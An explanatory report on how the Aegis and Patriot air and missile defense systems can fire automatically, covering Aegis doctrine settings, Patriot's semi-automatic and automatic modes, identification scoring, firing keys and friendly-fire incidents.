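# Automatic Engagement Modes of the Aegis and Patriot Air and Missile Defense Systems

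## What do Aegis and Patriot do, and who sits at the controls?

Aegis and Patriot are American systems for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Aegis is the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defense system. Each connects a large radar to computers, operator consoles and missile launchers. Since the 1980s, each has had settings that let the computer fire without a human order for every shot. The services keep much about the current settings secret. More is public about the first version of Patriot because of the Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual from the years when the system defended mainly against aircraft.

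### The two systems

The U.S. Navy developed Aegis in the 1970s to defend ships against aircraft, anti-ship cruise missiles, surface vessels and submarines. It entered service in 1983 on the cruiser USS Ticonderoga. Its main sensor is the SPY radar, a phased array that steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish. According to the Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the radar can search, track and guide missiles at the same time, and can follow more than 100 targets. A set of computers known as command and decision combines the sensor data, and a weapon control system calculates the intercepts. Aegis was later adapted to defend against ballistic missiles as well. Ships with the right software can hit them above the atmosphere with the SM-3 missile, or as they descend with the SM-6, which also works against aircraft and cruise missiles.

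All but three of the U.S. Navy's cruisers and destroyers carry Aegis. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025) reports that 74 Arleigh Burke destroyers had been delivered by August 2023, and that the Navy expected to still have nine aging Ticonderoga cruisers at the end of fiscal 2024. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Spain and Norway also operate, are building or are planning Aegis ships.

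Patriot travels by truck. Its basic fighting unit, the battery, has one radar, one engagement control station, a power plant, an antenna mast, up to eight launchers and about 90 soldiers. The system was first fielded in January 1984, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on it since the late 1970s. An upgrade in 1988 added a limited ability against short-range ballistic missiles. *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also lists cruise missiles and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle before they dive, among the system's current targets. The older PAC-2 interceptors explode near the target, while the newer PAC-3 family collides with it.

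Eighteen countries, including the United States, own Patriot or have agreed to buy it. The US Army had 15 Patriot battalions in 2019. It plans to add four more to relieve what it calls its "most stressed force element" (Trevithick, 2025, *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*).

### The people

The commanding officer of an Aegis ship is responsible for its weapons but cannot stand watch around the clock, so a tactical action officer stands in. The Navy training text *Division Officer Training* describes this officer as the commanding officer's representative for defending the ship and using its weapons. The commanding officer designates qualified officers in writing and usually gives them weapons release authority, the right to order a launch. The tactical action officer works in the combat information center, the room with the ship's sensor and weapon consoles.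 The watch team's supervisor there is usually its senior enlisted operations specialist, and the rest of the team varies with the ship's type and readiness.

A Patriot crew is much smaller than an Aegis crew. It works in the engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter that is the only part of the battery with people inside during an air battle. A tactical control officer and a tactical control assistant sit at two consoles, and a third soldier handles communications. In the 1987 manual, one console operator starts and monitors engagements while the other makes sure the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft. In the CSIS description, the officer approves the target and applies the rules of engagement, and the assistant executes the launch command.

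The tactical director and an assistant coordinate up to six batteries from a second shelter, at battalion. They can assign a target to a battery, change its firing restrictions and settle disagreements about what a target is. The air defense brigade and the Air Force are above them. A later manual, the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, gives brigade and battalion separate voice circuits for identification, which the tactical directors discuss, and engagements, which their assistants discuss. In Hawley's diagram of the system, engagement authority, the right to order or permit fire, comes from an Air Force controlling authority. A battery crew with a target on the screen and missiles ready can therefore still lack permission to shoot.

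### One engagement, from detection to assessment

In 1987 the U.S. Army divided a Patriot engagement into nine events, starting with the radar's search and ending with a judgment on whether the target is destroyed. Public accounts of Aegis are less detailed but follow much the same order. In *The shield of the fleet*, an article for the Navy, Watermolen (2025) describes detection, tracking, engagement and firing, and says the whole process takes seconds.

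Software runs detection in every mode. A Patriot crew can narrow the radar's search or switch off its transmissions, but the Army advised against changing the search sectors because doing so could only delay or prevent a detection. Once the radar is following an object steadily, the software opens a track, a record of the position, speed and identity the system assigns to the object. The battalion's computer then tries to match the new track with those from other batteries, neighboring battalions and the brigade, so that one aircraft does not appear on the screens as several. Aegis likewise matches tracks from the different sensors available to a ship.

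Classification determines whether the track is an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile. The computer does this too, and Hawley places it with detection at the start of the Patriot decision cycle. Classification matters more now than in 1987 because the crew has far less time to respond to a ballistic missile than to an aircraft.

Patriot has a separate switch for identification, which is the decision whether an object is friendly, hostile or unknown. This switch also has an automatic setting, which is easy to confuse with the engagement modes. With identification on manual, every track begins as unknown and an operator has to label it. With identification on automatic, which the Army preferred, the software scores each track. A track gains points for behavior that fits a friendly aircraft, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor, and loses points for behavior on the hostile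 list, such as entering prohibited airspace or jamming the radar. Every few seconds the software assigns an identity based on the total. The crew can choose among three sets of point values, for peacetime, rising alert and war. The values are in a classified volume. Operators and higher headquarters can overrule the result.

One input to that score is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. In the 1987 system, a valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military code of the day, immediately made the track a "true friend," even if an operator had labeled it otherwise. Silence is much weaker evidence, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be off, broken, or set to the wrong code, and an airliner does not carry the military code at all. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-46* taught soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles to read silence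 this way. If their equipment gets no correct Mode 4 reply, it tries Mode 3, which civilian aircraft also use. An answer in Mode 3 means a possible friend, while a wrong answer or none means unknown, not hostile. In Patriot's scoring, however, a silent aircraft earns no credit as a friend and can still lose points for straying out of its corridor, so a harmless flight could in principle reach a hostile score without any single item proving it hostile.

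Identity then determines whether the software may consider the track for engagement. So does the weapons control status, a restriction that headquarters places on the battery's airspace or on parts of it. Under the 1987 rules the two combined like this:

| Identity of the track | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind of friend | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
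| Unknown | Not eligible | Not eligible | Eligible for automatic fire |
| Hostile | Manual fire only | Eligible for automatic fire | Eligible for automatic fire |

Tracks that qualify go on to threat ranking. The crew has already entered the places to defend, up to 16 for a battery with six active at once, each with a priority from 1 to 8. For every track that threatens one of them, the software computes how long the battery can still wait:

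*time to last launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the interceptor*

If an aircraft is 60 seconds from an airfield and the interceptor needs 25 seconds to get there, 35 seconds remain. A negative figure means the target could arrive before the missile. The software ranks tracks by the priority of the place they threaten. Within each priority, it generally puts the shortest interceptor flights first, but a track with less than ten seconds left moves ahead of them. The software rechecks this order once a second.

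The engagement mode first makes a difference at the launch decision. In both modes, the software predicts where a missile launched now would meet the target and counts down to the moment when a hit becomes likely. In semi-automatic mode, the countdown is advisory, and the system fires only when an operator orders the engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires at tracks it classifies as eligible unless an operator stops it.

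Aegis crews face a similar choice, which they make partly through rules entered in advance. Watermolen writes that the operators select the weapon. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which develops the Aegis software, said in a 2021 interview, The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, that the software pairs weapons with targets. In his account, the operators monitor the process and can veto it. Both accounts can be right, since the crew decides how much to leave to the computer. However, Calabrese is describing his own company's product, and the interview does not show how often crews let the software choose the weapon.

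In either Patriot mode, once a person or the software orders an engagement, the remaining steps are largely automatic. The software picks a launcher, reserves radar time to guide the missile and sends a last IFF query. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the shot, and a valid reply in one of the simpler IFF modes puts it on hold. If the IFF equipment isn't working, the software skips this check and proceeds to launch.

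Guidance depends on the missile. The Patriot radar steers a PAC-2 interceptor close to the target. The missile then picks up radar energy reflected from the target and relays the signal to a computer on the ground, which works out course corrections. PAC-3 carries its own radar for the final approach. A Patriot operator can still abort a missile in flight. Many of the Navy's missiles need a separate radar on the ship to illuminate the target at the end of the flight. A destroyer has three of these illuminators and a cruiser has four, which limits how many of these missiles the ship can guide in their final approach at once. Newer missiles such as the SM-6 have their own seekers, which eases that limit.

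In the last step, assessment, the Patriot software marks a probable kill if contact with the missile ends when the intercept was due. An operator with definite information can confirm or correct that result. If no kill is established after a set delay, the software records a miss and evaluates the target for engagement again. In automatic mode, this seems to allow a second launch without a new human decision, although the manual does not explicitly describe that case.

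### In the loop, on the loop, and two meanings of "doctrine"

An operator who must act before each shot is "in the loop", and one who watches and can stop a shot is "on the loop". Hawley treats "on the loop" as another name for supervisory control, and considers Patriot in semi-automatic mode very much an in-the-loop system. Automatic mode puts the crew on the loop, as does what Calabrese calls "command by negation", in which an engagement goes ahead unless someone objects. According to the CSIS page, the final launch decision requires a human, but this is true of Patriot only in semi-automatic mode.

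The phrases can mislead because they cover only one step of the sequence. An operator who presses the engage switch is in the loop by definition, even though the software has already produced the track, classified it, usually identified it, and set its place in the queue. An operator with no other source of information may contribute little beyond pressing the switch.

"Doctrine" also has more than one meaning. In most military writing, it means written guidance for people, such as manuals and procedures. On an Aegis ship, a doctrine statement is a rule that the crew enters into the computer about what the system may do with tracks that meet certain conditions. The meaning in the 1987 Patriot manual is somewhere between the two, since the software "implements air defense firing doctrine" through values that the crew enters at start-up. So a report that a ship "followed its doctrine" may mean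 that the sailors obeyed a manual or that the computer carried out a rule they had entered.

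## How does an Aegis captain tell the computer when it may fire?

The captain of an Aegis ship gives the computer permission in advance, through rules called doctrine statements. These go into Command and Decision, the computer that governs what the radar and weapons do. Most of what is public about the rules comes from one visit by Paul Scharre to Dahlgren, Virginia, where the Navy trains Aegis crews. His *Army of None* (2018) reports an interview there with Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training center and had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage. Scharre had earlier led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Navy documents confirm parts of the account, but not the names of the settings.

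### Conditions and actions

A doctrine statement is an if-then rule. Integrated Publishing's *Fire Control Systems*, an undated Navy training text, says the statements "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions." Operators use them to manage the radar and the weapon control system as well as Command and Decision, so some may not involve firing.

The Navy's specification for ships' technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, also mentions a "doctrine management function" for inserting doctrine by hand, but it covers combat systems in general and doesn't list the Aegis settings.

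A firing rule therefore involves choosing the conditions that determine which tracks it covers and the setting that determines how far the computer may go with those tracks before a person must act.

### The four settings

With the manual setting, a person directs each engagement. Another Navy training text from Integrated Publishing describes such an engagement, though not specifically on an Aegis ship. The officer in charge tells the team the plan, selects a missile, and reports the signs of hostile intent to the anti-air warfare commander. As the target comes into range, the computer predicts where the missile would meet it, even though the engagement is manual. When the officer hears that the weapon system has locked on, they authorize "batteries release".

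The other three settings are types of doctrine that the captain can activate. Semi-Auto produces part of the firing solution, the calculation needed to hit the target, and leaves the final decision to an operator. Auto SM automates more of the engagement, but the system still does not fire until a person takes a deliberate action. "SM" presumably stands for Standard Missile, the Navy's main family of air defense missiles. Only Auto-Special lets the computer fire without deliberate human action.

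| Setting | What the computer does | Who must act, and when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supplies tracks and calculations | An operator, throughout the engagement and to fire | No launch |
| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution | An operator, before each launch | No launch |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | An operator, before each launch | No launch |
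| Auto-Special | Completes the engagement, including the launch | The captain or a delegated officer, beforehand, to activate the rule; afterwards a person acts only to stop a shot | The system fires |

The table describes the settings once the crew has unlocked the weapons with a key, a safeguard that applies to all four. Scharre does not explain which extra steps Auto SM automates, so it is unclear how Auto SM differs in practice from Semi-Auto. Auto SM and Auto-Special clearly differ, and by much more than their names suggest, so a report that a ship was "in auto" means little unless it gives the setting's full name.

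*In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) gives a conflicting list of the four modes: Semi-Automatic, Automatic Special, Automatic and Casualty. In Singer's Automatic Special, people set the priorities and the computer decides how to carry them out. In Automatic, the operators receive data but the system works without them. In Casualty, the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. This list has no manual mode, and it includes two modes more automatic than Automatic Special, which is the most automatic setting in Scharre's account.

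The two authors may be describing different software versions. "Casualty" might also refer to a damaged ship, since the Navy uses the word for equipment failures, but that is a guess. Scharre's list is better supported because it comes from a named officer who was in charge of training Aegis crews, and Scharre watched sailors use each setting. Singer's article gives no source for his.

### Matching the setting to the threat

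Each doctrine statement can have its own setting, so the ship can use different modes for different threats at the same time. In Scharre's example, one statement applies Auto SM to aircraft while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which may give less warning. A second look by a person is also more useful for aircraft, because they may turn out to be friendly or civilian.

Crews also group statements into packages. Galluch said a captain can activate all or some of them with one button, or each one separately. Non-saturation packages are for when the crew has time to evaluate every potential threat carefully. Saturation packages are for attacks with so many incoming weapons that the operators could not keep up.

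Galluch argued for saturation packages because the watch has few people, ten or twelve by his count. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) puts the number between 10 and 20. Galluch considered manual control good enough for one or two missiles. But when cruise missiles arrive from several directions, the same few people may also be directing fighters, fighting off patrol boats and launching a helicopter, and then, he said, "You can miss things coming in." For a raid like that, he would have a package ready on a single button. He called this a "kill or be killed" situation, which is when Auto-Special is appropriate.

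The rules in a package can overlap. A low, fast aircraft might meet the conditions of both the aircraft rule and the cruise missile rule, only one of which requires a person to act before the system fires. Galluch said that crews test how their statements overlap and what the effects will be. The public accounts do not explain which rule prevails.

### An invented rule and three tracks

The following example is invented. The real conditions and values are not public, and the numbers below serve only to show how such a rule would work. Suppose a destroyer is patrolling off a hostile coast to its east, and the captain has activated this statement:

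*If a track is faster than 450 knots, below 5,000 feet, on a bearing between 040° and 100° from the ship, closer than 20 nautical miles, and has given no valid military IFF reply, engage it in Auto-Special.*

Three tracks then appear:

| | Track A | Track B | Track C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it really is | Enemy cruise missile | Airliner | Friendly fighter with a failed transponder |
| Speed | 560 knots | 470 knots | 480 knots |
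| Altitude | 100 feet | 33,000 feet | 3,000 feet |
| Bearing | 070° | 060° | 085° |
| Range | 15 nautical miles | 18 nautical miles | 16 nautical miles |
| Valid military IFF reply | No | No | No |
| Conditions met | All five | Four of five | All five |
| Result | The system fires | The system does not fire | The system fires |

The computer has only the measurements in the table, not the top row, and by those measurements both the missile and the fighter qualify. Aegis has applied the rule to Track C exactly as the captain wrote it. The airliner meets every condition except altitude, so it does not qualify.

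The captain could change the rule in several ways, each with a drawback. Lowering the ceiling to 500 feet would exclude the fighter, but also a missile diving from high altitude. Removing the bearings that cover the fighters' return route would leave a gap for an attacker to use. Changing the setting to Auto SM would keep all five conditions and make the system wait for a person before firing at either track. That person might know that a fighter is due back from the east. Track A would need about 96 seconds to cover its 15 miles. That leaves some time to check two tracks, but much less time for each track if there are twenty.

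Another possible change is to exclude every track the watch team has labeled friendly. This would help only if the label is right and stays with the right object. A former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that an enemy drone and a friendly jet can appear at the same bearing and range, and that watchstanders or radar systems sometimes "swap tracks". The air defense commander for a group of ships can also impose an identity on a track over the data link, even if another ship disagrees. If that identity is wrong, the rule could fail on every ship that relies on it.

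Drones also make the speed condition harder to set. The same former commander would first think that an unknown track heading for the carrier at 340 knots and 10,000 feet was an F/A-18 fighter. The invented rule would not apply to any aircraft at that speed. If the captain lowered the threshold to catch slower drones, the rule would also cover more friendly aircraft.

### From draft to activation

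Work on the doctrine statements begins months before the ship deploys. A doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis, considers the expected missions, the intelligence and the region. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may need different statements from one going to the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ. The board then recommends statements to the captain, who approves them.

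The ship's technical manuals are supposed to help with this. The specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* calls for a volume with information "useful in development of ship doctrine". It must describe what the combat system can and cannot do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation, including in bad weather, near land and with equipment out of action. But the volume generally may not recommend how to use the system in a tactical situation, so the ship and its commanders must judge that themselves.

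Once the ship reaches its operating area, the crew tests the statements to find out whether anything there would trigger a rule in peacetime. Ziezulewicz's former commander described long streaks of radar clutter in the Red Sea that look like something heading for the ship at 780 knots and then disappear. Such clutter could trigger a rule that seemed sensible in home port. The crew also has to adjust the radar for the temperature and even for the sand in the air.

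The Fire Inhibit Switch, which is operated with a key, lets the crew run these tests on a ship full of live missiles. When the key is inserted, a red light comes on and the weapons stay disabled. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and enables the weapons. When the light is red or the key is removed, the hardware blocks a launch, and Galluch said that no voltage can reach the missile to ignite it. The software can therefore apply an Auto-Special rule to passing traffic without risking a launch.

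*VLS* (Schneider, 1987), an engineering paper, describes a "Launch Enable" switch that seems to be the same safeguard as the Fire Inhibit Switch. The launcher that most Aegis ships use holds its missiles upright below deck, permanently connected to their firing circuits. The key-operated switch, in the combat information center, controls relays that physically interrupt those circuits. The captain or the tactical action officer authorizes its use, and removing the permission at any point in a launch sequence prevents launches throughout the system. Schneider was the launcher program's technical director, so the paper is good evidence that such a key existed, but equating it with the Fire Inhibit Switch is an inference.

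The Navy's engineers saw the problem early. In the paper, Schneider acknowledged that automating the launcher, which had no crew of its own, moved people one step further from being able to intervene. The designers therefore required at least three independent interlocks, including both manual and automatic ones, on every function that could set off a missile. This put a person back in the loop as the ship moved to higher readiness, but still allowed fully automatic operation once the launcher was ready to fire.

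Custody of the firing keys was also part of a wider Navy system for preventing accidents. Undated training slides, which cite a 1994 tactical note, describe three "weapon postures". In *Weapon Posture 3*, for home port and local waters, the captain holds the firing devices, and preparing the weapons may take hours. In *Weapon Posture 2*, for routine travel on deployment, authorized people hold the devices, and preparing the weapons may take several minutes. In *Weapon Posture 1*, the devices are in place, and the weapons "may be in auto track/auto engage at command discretion."

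According to the notes to *Battle Group Operations*, even in that last posture a ship cannot fire until operators put the system in a more tactical mode. The same slide lists Posture 1 for air warfare in the Fifth Fleet, whose area includes the Persian Gulf. *Ship Systems Configuration* recommends that captains add a fourth column, "Tactical", to their own standing orders.

The slides give the "Saratoga incident" as the reason for the guidance, presumably meaning the night in 1992 when the carrier USS Saratoga mistakenly fired two missiles into a Turkish destroyer during an exercise. According to the notes to *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose*, the fleet had more than 15 major weapons accidents or incidents even after the postures took effect. *Weapon Postures & ROE* states that a posture does not limit a captain's right of self-defense but may impede the ship's ability to defend itself.

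Activating a rule that the crew has already built and tested takes seconds, so a captain can keep the rules switched off. Galluch said he was comfortable spending months at a time in the Gulf with no active doctrine, as long as it was "set up and tested and ready to go". In his account, ships do not sail with weapons doctrine active unless they expect a fight.

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless the captain has delegated this power in writing, in the ship's official orders, to the tactical action officer on watch. Someone investigating a launch should therefore be able to tell from those orders who had the authority to activate the doctrine.

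### The demonstration at Dahlgren

Galluch showed Scharre the four settings in a simulator, playing the captain while qualified sailors sat at the same terminals they would use at sea. The Navy did not allow Scharre to record the exact commands.

In the manual run, Galluch ordered the team to target a simulated track. Three sailors worked out the firing solution and called out each step as they finished it. The tactical action officer turned the key to green, Galluch gave the order, and a sailor pressed the fire button. Scharre timed the whole process at well under a minute. The officer turned the key back to red as soon as the missile had launched.

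For the next run, Galluch had the team activate Semi-Auto doctrine. The computer produced part of the firing solution, which cut the time by more than half, so the shot must have taken less than 30 seconds. The team then repeated the exercise in Auto SM, but Scharre does not give a time for that run.

Auto-Special came last. The rule was active and a simulated threat was on the screen, but nothing could fire because the key was still at red. When the officer turned it to green, the missiles launched within what Scharre calls "only a handful of heartbeats". The officer immediately turned the key back. In a final run, the team let the computer fire again and then pressed a button to abort the missile, which disappeared from the radar a few seconds later.

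These timings show only how quickly a trained team can carry out a decision it has already made, because each run had a single simulated track and nobody had to work out whether it was an airliner. The manual time includes the work on the firing solution, whereas Scharre began counting heartbeats for Auto-Special when the key turned, with the track already on the screen. Because the starting points differ, the two times cannot be used to calculate how much faster Auto-Special is.

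Scharre reasonably concluded that the crew he watched did not trust the automation and had not given up its judgment to it. But the officer turned the key with one particular target in view, and so in effect approved that shot. A crew under attack from many directions could hardly do the same for every missile. If the key works as Schneider described, turning it back to red would stop the ship's defense against everything else in the air. The crew would presumably leave it at green and rely on stopping individual shots, which is a weaker form of control than the one Scharre saw.

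### What newer software has changed

There appears to be no public information on whether current Aegis software still has these four settings under these names. The Navy and its contractors say more about which threats the newer versions, called baselines, can fight.

The largest change came with Baseline 9. Before it, engineers developed separate programs for air defense and ballistic missile defense, and a ship had to switch between them. Baseline 9 handles both at the same time, as Calabrese of Lockheed Martin confirmed in The War Zone's interview, so captains no longer have to choose which kind of attack to prepare for. Their rules for aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles may now have to operate at the same time, which would give the review board more overlaps to check. This last point is an inference, since the interview does not discuss doctrine statements.

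DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported in 2018 that further upgrades were coming, including Baseline 10 for the newest destroyers. In live firings, two versions of Baseline 9 had performed about as well as earlier software against single targets diving from high altitude. Tests against harder attacks were still to come, and the reported results did not cover the many simultaneous targets for which crews write saturation doctrine.

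Frequent software updates also make it harder for a crew to keep its skills current and can require regular retraining, as Filipoff points out in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*. The crew would be wise to retest its doctrine statements after an update, because the same rule may behave differently in the new software.

Training has shifted toward saturation attacks. *War is Not Fought in a Vacuum* (Timberlake, 2021) describes a nine-week course at Dahlgren for tactical action officers and three other watch positions on Baseline 9 ships. Timberlake writes that existing Navy publications prepared crews for one threat from one direction in the open ocean, while a capable enemy might fire hundreds of missiles from three directions. Students therefore spend at least 80 percent of the course in a simulator, where they practice telling friendly, neutral, suspect and hostile contacts apart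 before they face larger attacks.

Crews at sea can also get help from shore. After the destroyer USS Carney fought off missiles and drones in the Red Sea, its commanding officer credited a network of technicians ashore with helping the crew use and adapt Aegis, according to Fabey's *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*. If that help extends to doctrine statements, specialists ashore now help write the rules that the captain activates.

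## What changes when a Patriot crew switches from semi-automatic to automatic?

A Patriot crew has a switch with two positions, a cruder control than the separate rules an Aegis captain can write for each kind of threat. The fullest public account of what the switch does is still the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, which describes the console almost button by button. The displays and times below are from the late 1980s, and some have surely changed since.

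The two modes part only at the launch decision, so the switch mainly changes what happens when a countdown reaches zero.

### One track in both modes

Suppose the software has labeled an aircraft hostile, and the aircraft is heading for an airfield the battery defends. In either mode, the aircraft joins the "to-be-engaged queue", a list of the most threatening targets that are eligible for fire. Both console operators can call up this list, which shows waiting targets on the left and those with a missile already on the way on the right. The software re-ranks the queue every second, but the battery's operators see the order as it was when they last pressed the display button. A blinking track number means the order has changed since then. During a raid, someone has to keep pressing the button to know which target is next.

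Two times appear beside each waiting target. One is the time to last launch, after which a missile would arrive too late. The other, labeled TLR, shows in semi-automatic mode how long the target will take to reach the zone where a hit is likely. In this mode, a missile launches only if someone presses the ENGAGE switch, which the operator should do when TLR reaches zero and before the time to last launch runs out.

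In automatic mode, TLR is the number of seconds until the system fires. It can be longer than the semi-automatic figure either because the radar is too busy guiding other missiles or because the "operator override time" is still running. The override time, set from 0 to 30 seconds, is the minimum time a target must spend on the queue, where the operators can review it, before the system may fire. The letter D in front of the number means the radar is too busy, and a dash means the system is waiting only for the override time to end.

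The following numbers are invented. They assume that a launcher and the radar are free.

| | Aircraft detected far away | Aircraft that appears from behind a ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a hit becomes likely | 20 seconds | Already likely |
| Time to last launch | 50 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Semi-automatic | An operator should fire between 20 and 50 seconds; otherwise no launch | An operator should fire within 25 seconds; otherwise no launch |
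| Automatic, override time 15 seconds | The system fires at 20 seconds | The system fires at 15 seconds |
| Automatic, override time zero | The system fires at 20 seconds | The system fires at once |

The override time makes no difference for the distant aircraft, because it runs out before the aircraft comes into range. For the near aircraft, it is the only warning the crew gets. But with a setting as long as 30 seconds, the last useful time to launch at the near aircraft would pass before the override time ran out. The Army required both a minimum time on the queue and a launch in time to defend the airfield, but did not explain which requirement takes priority when they conflict.

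In automatic mode, operators can still fire by hand, for instance before the countdown ends. But unless they step in, the system fires without some of the judgment they would use in semi-automatic mode. For example, the software marks a target with an M if it predicts that a hill will hide the target from the radar before the missile arrives. The Army recommended that an operator wait for a better shot in such cases, but automatic mode does not wait. Automatic mode is better at saving missiles because it applies preset limits that reserve them for more important targets, while in semi-automatic mode a battalion operator has to apply those limits.

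*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the semi-automatic mode as management by consent and the automatic mode as management by exception. The U.S. Army's Patriot manual *FM 44-85* (1997) also uses the term "management by exception," but applies it to the controllers who manage the air battle, who are to prevent prohibited engagements instead of directing every engagement. If both the crew and these controllers work by exception, a shot can go ahead without anyone having approved that particular target. However, the Army expected much tighter control from higher command whenever friendly air forces had the advantage.

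The battalion has its own mode setting, and its computer can order automatic fire only if the battery is also in automatic mode and under centralized control. In semi-automatic mode, a battalion operator who wants a target shot sends an alert to the battery, where the tactical control assistant acknowledges it and presses ENGAGE. With another battalion command, "process for engagement", the operator picks the target and the computer determines when to engage it, in either mode and "without further operator action". Elsewhere in the same chapter, however, the Army writes that the battery's assistant presses ENGAGE after this command too, so its description leaves some doubt about who takes the last step, even in semi-automatic mode.

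### Holding a shot, and aborting one

In automatic mode, the crew controls the system mostly by blocking engagements. The simplest way to protect a track is to label it a friend, since the system never fires at friends. Labeling it unknown is much less safe. When identification is also automatic, that label only clears the previous one, and the software then assigns an identity from its own scoring. If an operator doubts a "hostile" label and marks the track unknown, the software could label it hostile again within seconds.

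An order to hold fire or cease fire on a track also blocks a launch. The software checks for such orders, and for any late change in the track's identity, just before it launches. When one battery fires, the battalion's computer automatically sends cease-fire messages to the other batteries following the same target so that they don't fire at it too.

The crew can press a switch to put a whole area under weapons hold, which allows only manual fire and so has much the same effect as leaving automatic mode. The battalion can also impose weapons hold on any battery over the data link, and the battery's computer accepts the change without any action by its crew.

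A person can abort a missile in flight in either mode, but Hawley's 2017 diagram of the decision cycle does not show which control does this. In the 1987 system, one drastic way was the RADIATE DISABLE switch, which turned off the radar, destroyed every missile in flight, and made the battery lose all its tracks. A crew might accept losing its tracks if it had just fired at the only aircraft in the sky, but probably not during a raid.

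Later versions may have a more selective control. The U.S. Army manual *Patriot Air Defense System*, from about 2000, describes a two-way data link between the control station and the missile that lasts from launch to the final approach. That link could presumably carry a command to a single missile.

### Identification has its own switch

A crew sets identification mode and engagement mode separately, so four combinations are possible. The Army wanted identification on automatic even when a higher headquarters had the authority to identify tracks. If engagement is on semi-automatic in that case, the software classifies tracks as hostile and a person decides whether to fire. The system can detect a track and launch an interceptor at it without any human action when both modes are on automatic.

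When a crew combines manual identification with automatic engagement, every track starts as unknown. Under weapons tight, the system does not engage a track until an operator presses the HOSTILE switch. Pressing it is in effect the order to fire, because the system then completes the engagement unless someone stops it. Under weapons free, the same settings would let the system fire at an unknown track that no one had examined. Both results follow from the 1987 rules, although the Army may never have meant crews to fight this way.

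### Different settings for missiles and aircraft

By the mid-1990s, crews could also treat ballistic missiles and aircraft differently. The *Test and Evaluation Plan* for Patriot's PAC-3 upgrades (Ash, Coard and colleagues, 1996) describes an Army test of new software in Texas and New Mexico. Its list of test conditions appears to pair automatic mode with ballistic missiles, and semi-automatic mode with aircraft and other targets with air-breathing engines. Identification mode is listed separately, to be tested in both manual and automatic. Hawley's account of 2003 is consistent with this, as he writes that some batteries were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode".

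Hawley criticizes automatic mode against aircraft but accepts that ballistic missiles need more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. He considers those engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part directly. Bertuccelli's rough timings, which might seem to contradict this, are about 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the tactical control officer to verify and identify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, while an Iraqi Al Samoud missile took three to four minutes to reach its target.

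But Patriot cannot use most of that flight. In 1997 the U.S. Army advised keeping places that needed protection from ballistic missiles within 20 kilometers of the battery, which suggests that Patriot intercepts missiles near the end of their flight. The crew therefore has much less time than the whole flight to make a decision that could affect the outcome. Bertuccelli's figures are also estimates from a set of slides, not measurements of crews at work.

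Using automatic mode for missiles and semi-automatic mode for aircraft seems a sensible compromise, since an operator must then approve each shot at aircraft, the targets most likely to be friendly. This protection depends on the software, which classifies each track as a missile or an aircraft before the mode setting applies. If the software misclassifies an aircraft as a ballistic missile, the track falls under the automatic setting, and the system fires unless someone catches the error.

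### Launchers on standby

Even in automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire if the crew has put the launchers on standby, which leaves the radar and software running. Commanders did this during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after Patriot had shot down a British aircraft. According to Hawley, they apparently wanted a "second look" before any further shot, while keeping Patriot in automatic mode.

This arrangement has a weakness because bringing a launcher back to ready has different effects in the two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it only prepares the launcher, and the operator still has to press ENGAGE. In automatic mode, if an eligible target is waiting, the system fires as soon as a launcher is available. Hawley describes how a battalion's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, and a battery in automatic mode shot down a US Navy F-18. The key at Dahlgren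 worked in much the same way when Auto-Special was active.

The operator override time might not help here. In the 1987 logic, it runs from when a target joins the queue, whatever the state of the launchers. If the target has been waiting for a minute while the launchers were on standby, a 15-second override time will have expired before they return to ready. Whether the 2003 software counted the time this way is not public. To prepare without risking a shot, the crew would have to switch to semi-automatic first or block automatic fire in some other way.

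A launcher holds four of the older missiles but up to 16 of the newer PAC-3, so a single change of status can now make four times as many missiles available to the system.

The 1987 system had another safeguard at the launcher, a key-operated switch with local and remote positions. The control station could not fire the missiles until soldiers turned the switch to remote, after which they had one minute to get at least 90 meters away. The switch protected people working on the launcher. It was of little use for controlling individual shots because someone had to walk up to the launcher to turn it.

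### Logic from the edge of space

Hawley, who took part in studies during Patriot's development, considers semi-automatic mode a small step beyond Hawk, the earlier air defense system, and automatic mode a leap. A systems engineer at the main contractor once told him that its engagement logic was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American system against ballistic missiles, which was deployed briefly in the 1970s.

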